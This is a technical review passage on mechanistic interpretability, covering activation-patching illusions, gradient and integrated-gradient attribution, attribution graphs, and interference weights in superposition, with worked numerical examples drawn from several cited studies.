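Researchers had noticed that editing a fact by changing an MLP's weights works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these edits closely resemble an intervention on a single direction, and that this intervention does almost nothing without its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

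### Illusions or ordinary distributed representations?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these patterns as facts about distributed representations, in which a feature is spread over many neurons. A network's inputs produce only a limited set of activations, and there is no reason for the differences between these activations to avoid the disconnected directions. A faithful direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part too.

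They argue this with a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues call h₃ the faithful direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2 the illusory one. Patching along either from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives the output 5. Wu and colleagues then remove the disconnected part of h₃:

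- The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2).
- The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), whose inner product with the connected part is 0.8.
- The patch adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), which raises the output from 1 to 1.8.

Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test rejects the direction it should accept. By the same calculation, the illusory direction keeps 40%. Makelov and colleagues rescale the connected part to length 1 in their experiments. Wu and colleagues expect this to make the problem worse, but in this network rescaling restores the full effect for both directions. With or without rescaling, the test fails to separate them, because a network with one output has only one connected direction, (0, 2, 1). The toy result doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2, whose MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so two directions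 there can have different connected parts.

Wu and colleagues also object that patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can halve when a probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is true, but the model in these experiments started with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads share the signal, so patching a single component need not change the answer.

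The objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Each direction came from a single pair of facts, and the researchers tested it on that same pair, so a direction that simply produces the source run's answer would pass. The name-order experiments are better evidence because they were tested on new names, places and sentence templates.

### What evidence would decide

Makelov and colleagues consider another reading of their results, in which the MLP does represent name order, but in two directions whose effects cancel. In the small example, the direction (1, 1)/√2 contributes 1 and (1, −1)/√2 contributes −1. This describes the same numbers as a disconnected and a dormant coordinate, so more patches between those two runs can't distinguish the two descriptions. In their toy network, too, rotating the axes gives the illusory direction the faithful one's role. Calling the direction illusory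 assumes that the original units are the right ones for an explanation. Makelov and colleagues make this assumption about heads and MLPs because these components seem to do different kinds of work.

Ordinary inputs could provide better evidence. If the two directions sometimes vary separately in natural text and the output changes accordingly, the model does use them. If the dormant part never changes without a patch, the path is active only under intervention.

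Makelov and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on how one splits up a direction. They trained a direction in an MLP with random weights, patched along it, and added the resulting change in that MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the original direction had. Patching a direction can therefore have an effect even in an MLP that has learned nothing about names, as long as the MLP receives the signal and can write to the residual stream. This is a strong reason not to infer from the patch that GPT-2's MLP normally carries the signal. Wu and colleagues are still right that a large disconnected part is not enough to reject a direction.

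It is less clear how often this happens. Makelov and colleagues expect such a direction in nearly any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to models, then trained DAS on those models. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful patches on the "he" or "she" task worked mainly through the added pathways. An optimised search can find an unused path when one is available, but the experiment doesn't show how many such paths ordinary models contain.

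The way a direction is trained also matters. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the trained direction's effect with that of patching the whole activation, which requires no training. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the parts' effects add up to the effect of the whole, to first order. In the small example, 1 and −1 add up to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. For GPT-2's MLP, the direction's effect is 46.7% and the whole activation's is −8%, so the rest contributes about −55% if the first-order rule holds.

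Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this kind of excess to objectives that reward a larger effect, like the one Makelov and colleagues used. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way in the model's final state moved the answer about a film review three times as far as replacing the whole review did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. But an excess doesn't mean that a direction is unused. Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%).

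### Sparse autoencoders and the same mistake

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. If editing one of these features changes behaviour as expected, researchers often treat that as evidence of the feature's role. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of the method and uses the patching case as a counterexample to this reasoning.

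In one example, the activation is (2, 0, 1) in the source run and (0, 0, 0) in the base run, and the output is the sum of coordinates 2 and 3. Patching the base run along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes its activation to (1, 1, 0). The output is now 1, as in the source run, but coordinate 3, which normally carries the signal, is still 0. A feature along the patched direction could be useful for controlling the model without being part of its mechanism.

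The survey therefore counts a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence for a mechanistic role. Stronger evidence includes tests of alternative pathways. The example assumes that we know which coordinate carries the signal, a point Makelov and Wu dispute in GPT-2, so it shows that the mistake is possible, not that it is common.

### Gradient times change in activation

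Gradient attribution rests on a linear approximation. Let M(h) be the score when a component has activation h, with everything after it recomputed. For a small change d,

M(h + d) ≈ M(h) + (gradient at h) · d

Replacing h with r is a change of d = r − h. Substituting this and rearranging gives the first-order estimate of the ablation effect:

M(h) − M(r) ≈ (gradient at h) · (h − r)

If h is a single number and M is smooth, the error is ½M″(c)(h − r)² for some c between r and h. Halving h − r therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. This helps less when M has sharp bends, as with a ReLU, because even a small change can cross from a flat part to a steep one.

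Three small functions show how the estimate can fail. In each, the replacement value r is 0.

**Saturation.** Let M be h capped at 10, and let h be 15. Removing the component lowers M from 10 to 0, but a small change in h near 15 has no effect on M, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. This is common where several components each supply more than enough evidence for an answer.

Attribution can mislead when a component's effects along two paths nearly cancel. Suppose the score is M = 10h − 9h² and the component's value h is 1. The component raises the score by 10 along one path and lowers it by 9 along the other, for a net effect of 1. The gradient at h = 1 is 10 − 18 = −8, so the attribution is −8. The attribution includes the correct effect for the first path but twice the actual effect for the second, which makes a slightly helpful component look very harmful.

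**A component can keep another component off.** Suppose a component outputs h = 3 and M = 5 − ReLU(2 − h), where the ReLU is a neuron that promotes a wrong answer. The component keeps this neuron off. Removing the component sets h to 0, which activates the neuron and lowers M from 5 to 3. The attribution is zero because the neuron stays off when h changes slightly. The triangle of features had the same problem, because *a* prevented *c* from appearing in the output.

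### Following the change from start to finish

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole route from r to h instead of measuring it at one end:

score = (h − r) · average over t from 0 to 1 of [gradient at r + t(h − r)]

Adding up the slope of M from r to h gives the total change in M, so for a single component the attribution equals M(h) − M(r) exactly. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 10 and 0 from 10 to 15, so it averages 2/3 and the attribution is 15 × 2/3 = 10. The table compares the methods.

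| Example | True effect | Gradient in the normal run | Gradient in the replacement run | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 10 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Cancellation | 1 | −8 | 10 | 1 |
| Keeping a neuron off | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Ablation would be simpler for a single component, but the method can score many components at once by moving them all together from their replacement values to their normal values. In practice, researchers approximate the average with a limited number of steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass.

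Integrated gradients scores add up to the joint effect of the components moved, but they needn't match the effects of ablating each one separately. For example, A and B are redundant if each outputs 10 and M is their sum, capped at 10. Moving both from 0 to 10 at the same rate raises M only during the first half of the route, so each scores 5. Yet ablating either one alone has no effect, and neither does a small change in either. The scores show that the pair matters, but the equal split depends on the route. Moving A all the way before B would give A all the credit. The route may also pass through activations the model never produces, which carry the same risks as any other unnatural activation.

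In counterfactual variants, the replacement value can come from a second run on a closely matched prompt instead of being zero, which usually makes the change smaller. A researcher can also measure the gradient in the replacement run, which detects the component that keeps a neuron off but overestimates its effect, as the table shows. Using the gradients from both runs makes it less likely that a flat region at one end will hide a component. But averaging the two still gives only 7.5 in the saturation example and 1.5 for the neuron, so candidates need checking with real patches.

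Neither variant fully accounts for components that matter mainly in combination. Chen and colleagues adjusted their attribution ranking by measuring how features near the cutoff interacted with those already selected. With 50 features in Llama-3.2-1B, the adjustment reduced the average divergence from the original model's predictions from 1.33 to 1.22. With 200 features, it made no difference.

### What an attribution graph shows

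An attribution graph maps the direct contributions between features on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues score these contributions in a rebuilt and frozen version of the model. Without the freezing, their largest replacement for the MLPs of an 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on only about half of a set of test prompts. For a chosen prompt, they therefore also add the remaining errors back as fixed terms, so that the rebuilt model reproduces the original's activations and output on that prompt exactly.

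Each contribution is an edge of the graph, equal to the source activation times the virtual weight, counting routes through the frozen attention heads. A feature activates if the sum of its incoming edges passes a threshold.

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote words with the right first letters, to a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" has very little influence in the graph. They suspect it mainly affects where the heads attend, which their method takes as given. The graph can therefore show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position.

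An attribution graph also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt. If one feature helps by keeping another off, the graph omits the suppressed feature and therefore the edge that suppresses it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but can diverge further away. When they intervened on features in the original model, the effects were generally in the direction the graphs predicted, with some deviations.

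### Why an edge may not hold on another prompt

Suppose a source feature reaches a target feature at a later position only through one attention head. The virtual weight is then the head's attention to the source position times a constant, which we set to 1. The target activates if its total input is above 2.

| Prompt | Source activation | Attention | Edge | Other inputs | Total input | Target activation |
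|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On prompt 1, the source supplies most of the target's input. On prompt 2 the head attends elsewhere, on prompt 3 the target lacks support from other features, and on prompt 4 the source is inactive. A graph of prompt 1 is accurate about that prompt, but it doesn't show that the source generally activates the target. Even on prompt 1, the edge differs from the effect of ablating the source. Removing the source lowers the total input by 1.6, to 1, which is below the threshold, so the target's activation falls by the full 2.6.

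To claim that a model generally forms acronyms in a particular way, researchers would need to find the same paths for many acronyms and test them with interventions. Reading the replacement model's weights directly would avoid depending on one prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found the weights harder to interpret than the graphs because many weights reflect interference.

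## What makes a connection interference rather than mechanism?

Reading a model's virtual weights directly requires knowing which of them reflect interference. Olah and colleagues proposed two definitions of interference in July 2025 and compared them in toy models. They describe the work as preliminary and say they have low confidence in all of it.

### Why the weights overlap too

Suppose a network has to copy 100 features, each to its own output. With 100 dimensions, it could give each feature a virtual weight of 1 to its own output and set the other 9,900 weights to 0, but with 20 dimensions it can't. The virtual weights are then the entries of U = WᵀW, where W has 20 rows and 100 columns, so the 2,000 numbers in W determine all 10,000 virtual weights.

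We can work out how large the unwanted weights have to be. If each feature's direction has length 1, the eigenvalues of U add up to 100. At most 20 of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least 100²/20 = 500, which is also the minimum for the squares of all the entries in U. The 100 wanted weights supply 100 of this, and the unwanted ones must supply at least 400. Their typical size (the root mean square) is therefore at least 0.2. For n features in m dimensions,

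sum of squared unwanted weights ≥ n²/m − n

For the triangle of three features in two dimensions, the minimum is 9/2 − 3 = 1.5, which equals the sum of the squares of its six −1/2 weights. Training can move the unwanted weights around, but it can't eliminate them while keeping every feature at full strength. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition. It should also occur in a transformer wherever features in one layer affect features in another through the smaller residual stream.

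### Two definitions

The first definition compares the network with an uncompressed one that has a dimension for every feature:

interference = observed weight − weight in the uncompressed network

The second depends on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The researcher removes one virtual weight at a time and calculates

loss effect = loss without the weight − loss with the weight

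A weight counts as interference if its loss effect is zero or negative, so that removing it does no harm.

The weight of −1/2 from *a* to *c* in the triangle is interference under each of the definitions. An uncompressed network would have 0 there. Removing the weight also lowers the loss, because the output for *c* is then 1 instead of 1/2 when both features are active at strength 1.

They can disagree when features tend to occur together. Suppose a network has one dimension to record both whether a text contains "December" and whether it contains "Christmas", and all four of its virtual weights are 1/2. Of the texts with either word, 90% contain both and 10% contain only "December". The table shows the network's output for "Christmas", with and without the weight from "December".

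| Words in the text | Correct output | With the weight | Without the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (90%) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "December" only (10%) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average squared error is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 with the weight and 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 without it, so the weight is helpful by the second definition. But a network with two dimensions would copy each word separately and have no such weight, so by the first definition the whole weight is interference. The definitions also differ on the weight from "December" to its own output, which is 1/2 instead of 1. By the first definition, this is a true weight of 1 plus interference of −1/2, while by the second, the whole weight is helpful.

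The example comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026). In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, they trained networks to compress and recover lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. Words that often occur together ended up with similar directions, so "December" helped recover "Christmas". The effect was stronger when the networks had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. Prieto and colleagues call it constructive interference, but it isn't interference by the second definition.

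The first definition is useful for working out what a network would compute if it had more room, and the second for working out what helps the network as it is. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses the second, and so does the rest of this discussion except where noted.

The second definition has problems too. It counts both weights of a redundant pair as interference, because removing either one alone does no harm. A harmful weight may also be a side effect of a useful arrangement. The triangle's weights of −1/2 do harm, but two dimensions can't hold the third feature without some overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the benefit of a whole arrangement by comparing its reconstruction error with that of the best arrangement without overlap.

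Olah and colleagues doubt that the uncompressed weights can generally be recovered by treating the observed weights as a compressed sum of them and solving for the originals, although the first definition seems to suggest this method. Suppose a network has to double two features that share one dimension, with one pointing up and the other down. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but if the weights of the larger network simply added up, the shared weight would be 4.

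### Comparing two training runs

The first toy model was trained to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. Olah and colleagues stopped training early because this made the results look more like those from an earlier study of a small language model. They trained a second network from a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the sampled data, and compared the two networks' virtual weights.

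The helpful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but an interference weight in one network was unrelated to the corresponding weight in the other. After full training, the helpful weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still didn't agree.

This suggests that we could test real models by training them twice and trusting the weights that recur. However, the features in this toy model were independent. When features are correlated, the data can push different networks towards the same arrangement. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patterns of overlap between classes correlated at 0.80 or more across image classifiers trained from different seeds. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to have similar directions. Some of this overlap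 may be helpful, like the weight from "December" to "Christmas", but agreement between seeds doesn't show whether it is.

In the copying task, the helpful weights are also much larger than most of the others, so a researcher could find them by size. Olah and colleagues wanted a harder case, because in the small language model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) had helpful and interfering weights of similar sizes. They trained a network with 128 features and 16 dimensions to compute

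y = ReLU(Ax + v)

Here v is −0.1 for every output, and A is a random matrix that connects features only within eight separate groups. About a tenth of the possible connections within each group are non-zero, with values between 0 and 1, so A has about 205 non-zero weights out of 16,384, some of them very small. In the trained network, the helpful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Finding a suitable set-up took some searching, and its properties didn't last when training continued to convergence. The model therefore shows that such an overlap is possible, but not that it is typical.

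### Four cheap substitutes for the loss

Both definitions are too expensive to apply to every weight in a large model. Ten million features have 100 trillion virtual weights between them. A researcher would have to store and train all of these to use the first definition, or test each one to use the second. Olah and colleagues considered four cheaper scores:

- the size of the weight
- expected attribution, which is the weight's average effect on its target
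- target-weighted attribution, which gives more credit for effects on strongly active targets
- frequency, which is how often the weight has an effect

The invented example below shows how these scores can differ. Each source has strength 1 when active. Connection P's target is always off when its source is on, so P never affects the output. Q correctly activates its target, and R slightly activates a target that should be off. Expected attribution is the weight times the frequency, and target-weighted attribution multiplies this by the target's activation.

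| | P (no effect) | Q (helpful) | R (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| How often the source is active | 0.1% | 10% | 20% |
| Target's activation at those times | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Expected attribution | 0.0009 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Target-weighted attribution | 0 | 0.04 | 0.006 |

Size ranks P first, although P does nothing. Expected attribution and frequency both rank R first. Only target-weighted attribution ranks Q first, and even it would rank R first if R's target were as active as Q's. None of the four scores depends on whether an effect is correct, so they can filter out weights that do little but can't reliably filter out harmful ones.

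A weight's size is an especially unreliable guide to whether it is interference when the features it connects never occur together. Olah and colleagues trained another toy model on two sets of 100 features, and on any input only features from one set could be active. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. A weight between two features that are never active together doesn't increase the training loss, so training does little to shrink it.

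To test the scores, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if its loss effect was above 0.0001. They first checked what share of the real weights each score could find without including too many others. This treats a barely useful weight as equal to a vital one, so they also added up the loss effects of the weights each score selected, and found these results much more promising. But the sum ignores interactions between the weights.

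### Copy suppression

The second definition also applies to whole components, as long as the researcher chooses the data carefully. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that one head in GPT-2 small lowers the model's loss on ordinary text. The same head looks like interference if the researcher tests it only on completing sentences about John and Mary, because there it lowers the logit of the right answer.

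For example, given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes the right answer, "war", more likely. In the sentences about John and Mary, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appears earlier in the text, so the head suppresses it in the same way, even though "Mary" is correct. The suppression is usually too weak to change the model's answer.

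McDougall and colleagues checked this account against the head's weights. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, where 0% would mean removing that effect entirely. The test used general web text, so it is much better evidence about the head's role than the head's score on one kind of sentence.

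Whether a component helps therefore depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose that removing a head lowers the loss by 0.2 on 5% of texts and raises it by 0.05 on the rest. The loss rises on average by 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0375, so the head is helpful overall. A researcher who tested it only on the 5% would conclude that it is harmful.

Even a head that helps overall may have formed for some other reason. Removing this head's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head may exist to keep the model from being too sure of its predictions. McDougall and colleagues mention this possibility but also suggest that the head may have formed to correct naive copying, with better calibration as a side effect.

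The head also contributes to self-repair, because it has less to suppress when a researcher removes the name movers. This head and a similar one together account for 39% of the self-repair on the task.

### Heads that interfere with a task

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) calls a head "interfering" if it makes a model worse at a chosen task, whether or not shared dimensions are the cause. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Gradient descent first finds gates that make the correct text more likely. It then adjusts them in two separate runs from that starting point, one with a slight pressure towards 1 and the other towards 0.

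- A facilitating head keeps a gate near 1 even under pressure towards 0.
- An interfering head keeps a gate near 0 even under pressure towards 1.
- An irrelevant head's gate goes whichever way the pressure pushes it.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated it with ten random seeds for each model and task. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of heads among the four models.

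| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every run | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

Many heads interfere in some run, but hardly any do so in every run. The model and the task stay the same between runs, so the label must depend partly on the other gates. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head can help or interfere depending on which other heads are active, and that any one of several different sets of heads can be enough for a task. In copy suppression, for example, a head that suppresses copied words has little left to suppress if the gates turn off the heads that copy them.

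The labels predict the effects of ablation. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, and removing interfering heads made it more likely. But Nam and colleagues tested this with the other gates at their fitted values, so we can't infer from the result what removing the same head would do in the unmodified model. An "interfering" label is evidence about a head's effect on one task with one set of active heads, not evidence that the head is useless to the model.

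### Can safety research ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues tentatively think that researchers studying alignment can ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than the others. They regard interference weights as noise that would mostly disappear if the network had enough room. But they say they are not fully convinced, and that understanding a whole model from its weights may depend on whether researchers can ignore the interference.

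One reason for doubt is that interference may help to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail. Sparsity limits interference on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change many features slightly, choosing each change so that its effect on the target goes in the same direction. If the changes have a combined length L, the largest possible shift in the target's reading, before any ReLU, is

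L × √(sum of the squared unwanted weights into the target)

In the network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, this sum averages at least 400/100 = 4 per target. For a target whose sum is 4, an attacker can shift the reading by 2L without changing the target feature. Changing that feature by L would shift its reading only by L.

In their 2022 toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, but they hesitated to extend this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making features sparser increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable, while training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they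 could test only whether training against attacks reduces superposition, because nobody knows how to control superposition in a real network. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as an indirect sign of less superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues also found that superposition was enough to make a toy network vulnerable. When they gave it one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Attacks designed for one toy network worked on another 98% of the time if correlated data had given both the same arrangement of features, but 5% if the features were uncorrelated.

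Stevinson and colleagues' results for image classifiers suggest that interference only partly explains adversarial examples. They used the overlap between classes to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.89 for a classifier with ten classes squeezed into two dimensions, but at only 0.16 with ten dimensions. They don't claim that superposition is necessary for adversarial examples, and they expect other weaknesses to matter more in some networks.

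There is some evidence from language models too. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found that interference between seemingly unrelated features is partly shared between models. They used patterns from two small models to influence the outputs of larger ones.

A weight can therefore be useless or slightly harmful on ordinary text and still matter when someone chooses the input to exploit it. A researcher studying what a model has learned to do could reasonably leave such weights out, but one studying what an attacker could make it do would need to include them.

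Filtering by loss can also remove weights that belong to a mechanism. Suppose a weight lowers the loss by 1, but only on the one input in a million that contains a rare trigger. Its average loss effect is 0.000001, a hundredth of the threshold that Olah and colleagues used in their toy models. With that threshold, a researcher would discard the weight as interference, even though the behaviour it supports might be what a safety researcher needs to find.

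## How much interference has been found in a trained language model?

The designers of the toy models chose which inputs should affect which outputs, so they could check whether a connection belonged there. Nobody knows in advance which connections belong in a model trained on ordinary text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) instead measured how individual connections (virtual weights) affect a small transformer's predictions. Roughly half of the virtual weights were useless or harmful, but their total harm was less than a tenth of the total benefit from the rest.

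### 331 million connections in a one-layer model

The model has one layer, with four attention heads, an MLP of 1,024 neurons and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has about 2.9 million parameters. Because it has no layer normalisation, everything except the MLP and the attention patterns is linear, and each route through the model is otherwise a fixed product of matrices. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens from documents labelled as English or computer code.

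They then replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 sparse features, adding its remaining errors back as a correction. This let them write the model as connections between 4,096 input tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 features and 4,096 output logits. The 5,120 inputs in the table are the tokens and positions combined.

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20.97 million |
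| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20.97 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.78 million |
| Inputs to logits through each head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.89 million |
| Inputs to features through each head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.89 million |
| Pairs of inputs to each head's attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.86 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters.

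### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output distribution, for better or worse. Let *a* be the list of the weight's effects on all the logits, and *p* the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

The variance runs over the vocabulary and counts each token in proportion to its probability. It is zero if the weight raises every logit by the same amount, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged. Half the variance approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight *w* that affects only the logit of token *j*, from a source with activation *s*,

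effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²p_j(1 − p_j)

Even a large weight has little effect if its source is rarely active or if its target is implausible whenever the source is active.

Helpfulness is the loss effect from the toy models, the average rise in loss when a researcher removes the weight. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in units called nats. For a weight to a single logit, the exact formula is

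helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × c]

where c is 1 if *j* is the token that comes next and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a weight adds 3 to the logit of a token that the model gives a probability of 0.01. Removing it has one of two results:

- If another token comes next, the loss changes by log(1 − 0.01 × 0.95), a fall of about 0.0095.
- If the promoted token comes next, the loss rises by 3 − 0.0095, or about 2.99.

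The two balance when the token comes next in 0.0095/3 of such cases, or about 0.3%. Above that rate the weight is helpful, and below it the weight is harmful. Its effectiveness is ½ × 9 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.045 at any rate, because effectiveness doesn't depend on which token comes next. (The exact KL divergence is about 0.020, so the approximation is loose for a weight this large.)

Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every virtual weight, over about 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so determining even whether its average effect is positive takes a lot of text.

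### From "IN" to "utions"

The weight from "IN" to "utions" came up in a study of how the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in the training data in capitalised titles of academic papers. The correct token after "IN" is "E". The direct route from the input scores " Mrs" highest, the attention heads score "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. "E" gets the highest combined score because all three routes score it fairly highly.

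Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, c in the helpfulness formula is always 0 for this weight, and what remains is always negative. But the other routes lower the logit of "utions" so much that its probability stays tiny, and the harm is roughly proportional to that probability. If the probability were one in a million, a weight that added 3 to the logit would raise the loss by only about a millionth of a nat. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

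When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" was no longer first. The top of the list was now all upper-case continuations, starting with "T" and then "E". The order changed so much because effectiveness varies far more than size. For these weights, the median size is about a third of the maximum, but the median effectiveness is about a ten-thousandth of the maximum.

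### Chinese text, French endings and newlines

Large weights can also be the useful ones. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters. It suppresses tokens such as " European". These weights are helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness instead of size barely changes their order.

Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, yet its largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but the feature's most harmful weights are still mixed in with helpful ones.

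A feature for newlines in code shows how large weights can cancel. It is strongly active only on newline tokens, and its most active examples all come from repeated declarations. Its largest positive weights on the direct route come from positions, but position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, with almost exactly the opposite effect. The direct weights alone therefore make the feature look more dependent on how far into the text a token is than it really is. In a sample of 271 texts, each increase of 1 in one contribution went with a decrease of about 0.99 in the other. Their sum supplied at most about 30% of the input the feature needs to become active.

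The most effective weights into this feature are positive from the newline token and negative from other whitespace tokens. The attention heads respond to signs of code earlier in the text, such as "public" and ");", at both newlines and other whitespace. The negative weights keep the feature off at the other whitespace.

These negative weights would get an attribution of zero wherever they keep the feature off, just like the component that keeps a neuron off. Turner and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the feature's activation without each weight and working out how the change would affect the logits.

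### Half the weights, a small part of the effect

To estimate how common interference is across the whole model, Turner and colleagues randomly sampled 7,765 virtual weights and measured the helpfulness of each over a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% were helpful, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful. Many of the averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but tens of percent of the weights were reliably helpful.

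Slightly more than half of the sampled weights are interference, but their combined effect is much smaller than that of the helpful weights. The helpful weights had a combined helpfulness of 0.000144 nats, and the harmful ones had a combined harm of 0.0000112 nats, about a thirteenth as much. Scaling these sums up to 331 million weights gives roughly 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. For comparison, the model's loss on new text is 3.38 nats, 4.94 lower than if it gave every token the same probability. The scaled-up figures are crude because the effects of separate removals aren't additive and a few weights dominate the sums, but they suggest that the harm is small relative to the help, though not negligible.

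The helpfulness is also concentrated in a small share of the weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. But 2.43% of 331 million is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These percentages come from adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and nobody tested how well the model works when pruned to only those weights.

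They did prune it by effectiveness, starting with the least effective weights, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.011 nats means the typical probability of the right token falls by about 1% of its value, and a rise of 0.070 nats means it falls by about 7%. Pruning by size did far worse at every level. Even pruning by effectiveness hurt performance badly when it left only 1% of the weights, which is about as many weights as the original model has parameters.

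We can't conclude from the small drop in performance that the discarded 70% of weights were all interference. If 47.6% of the weights are helpful and only 30% remain, at least 17.6% of all the weights were both helpful and discarded, though most of these evidently helped very little.

### Why the most effective weights are helpful

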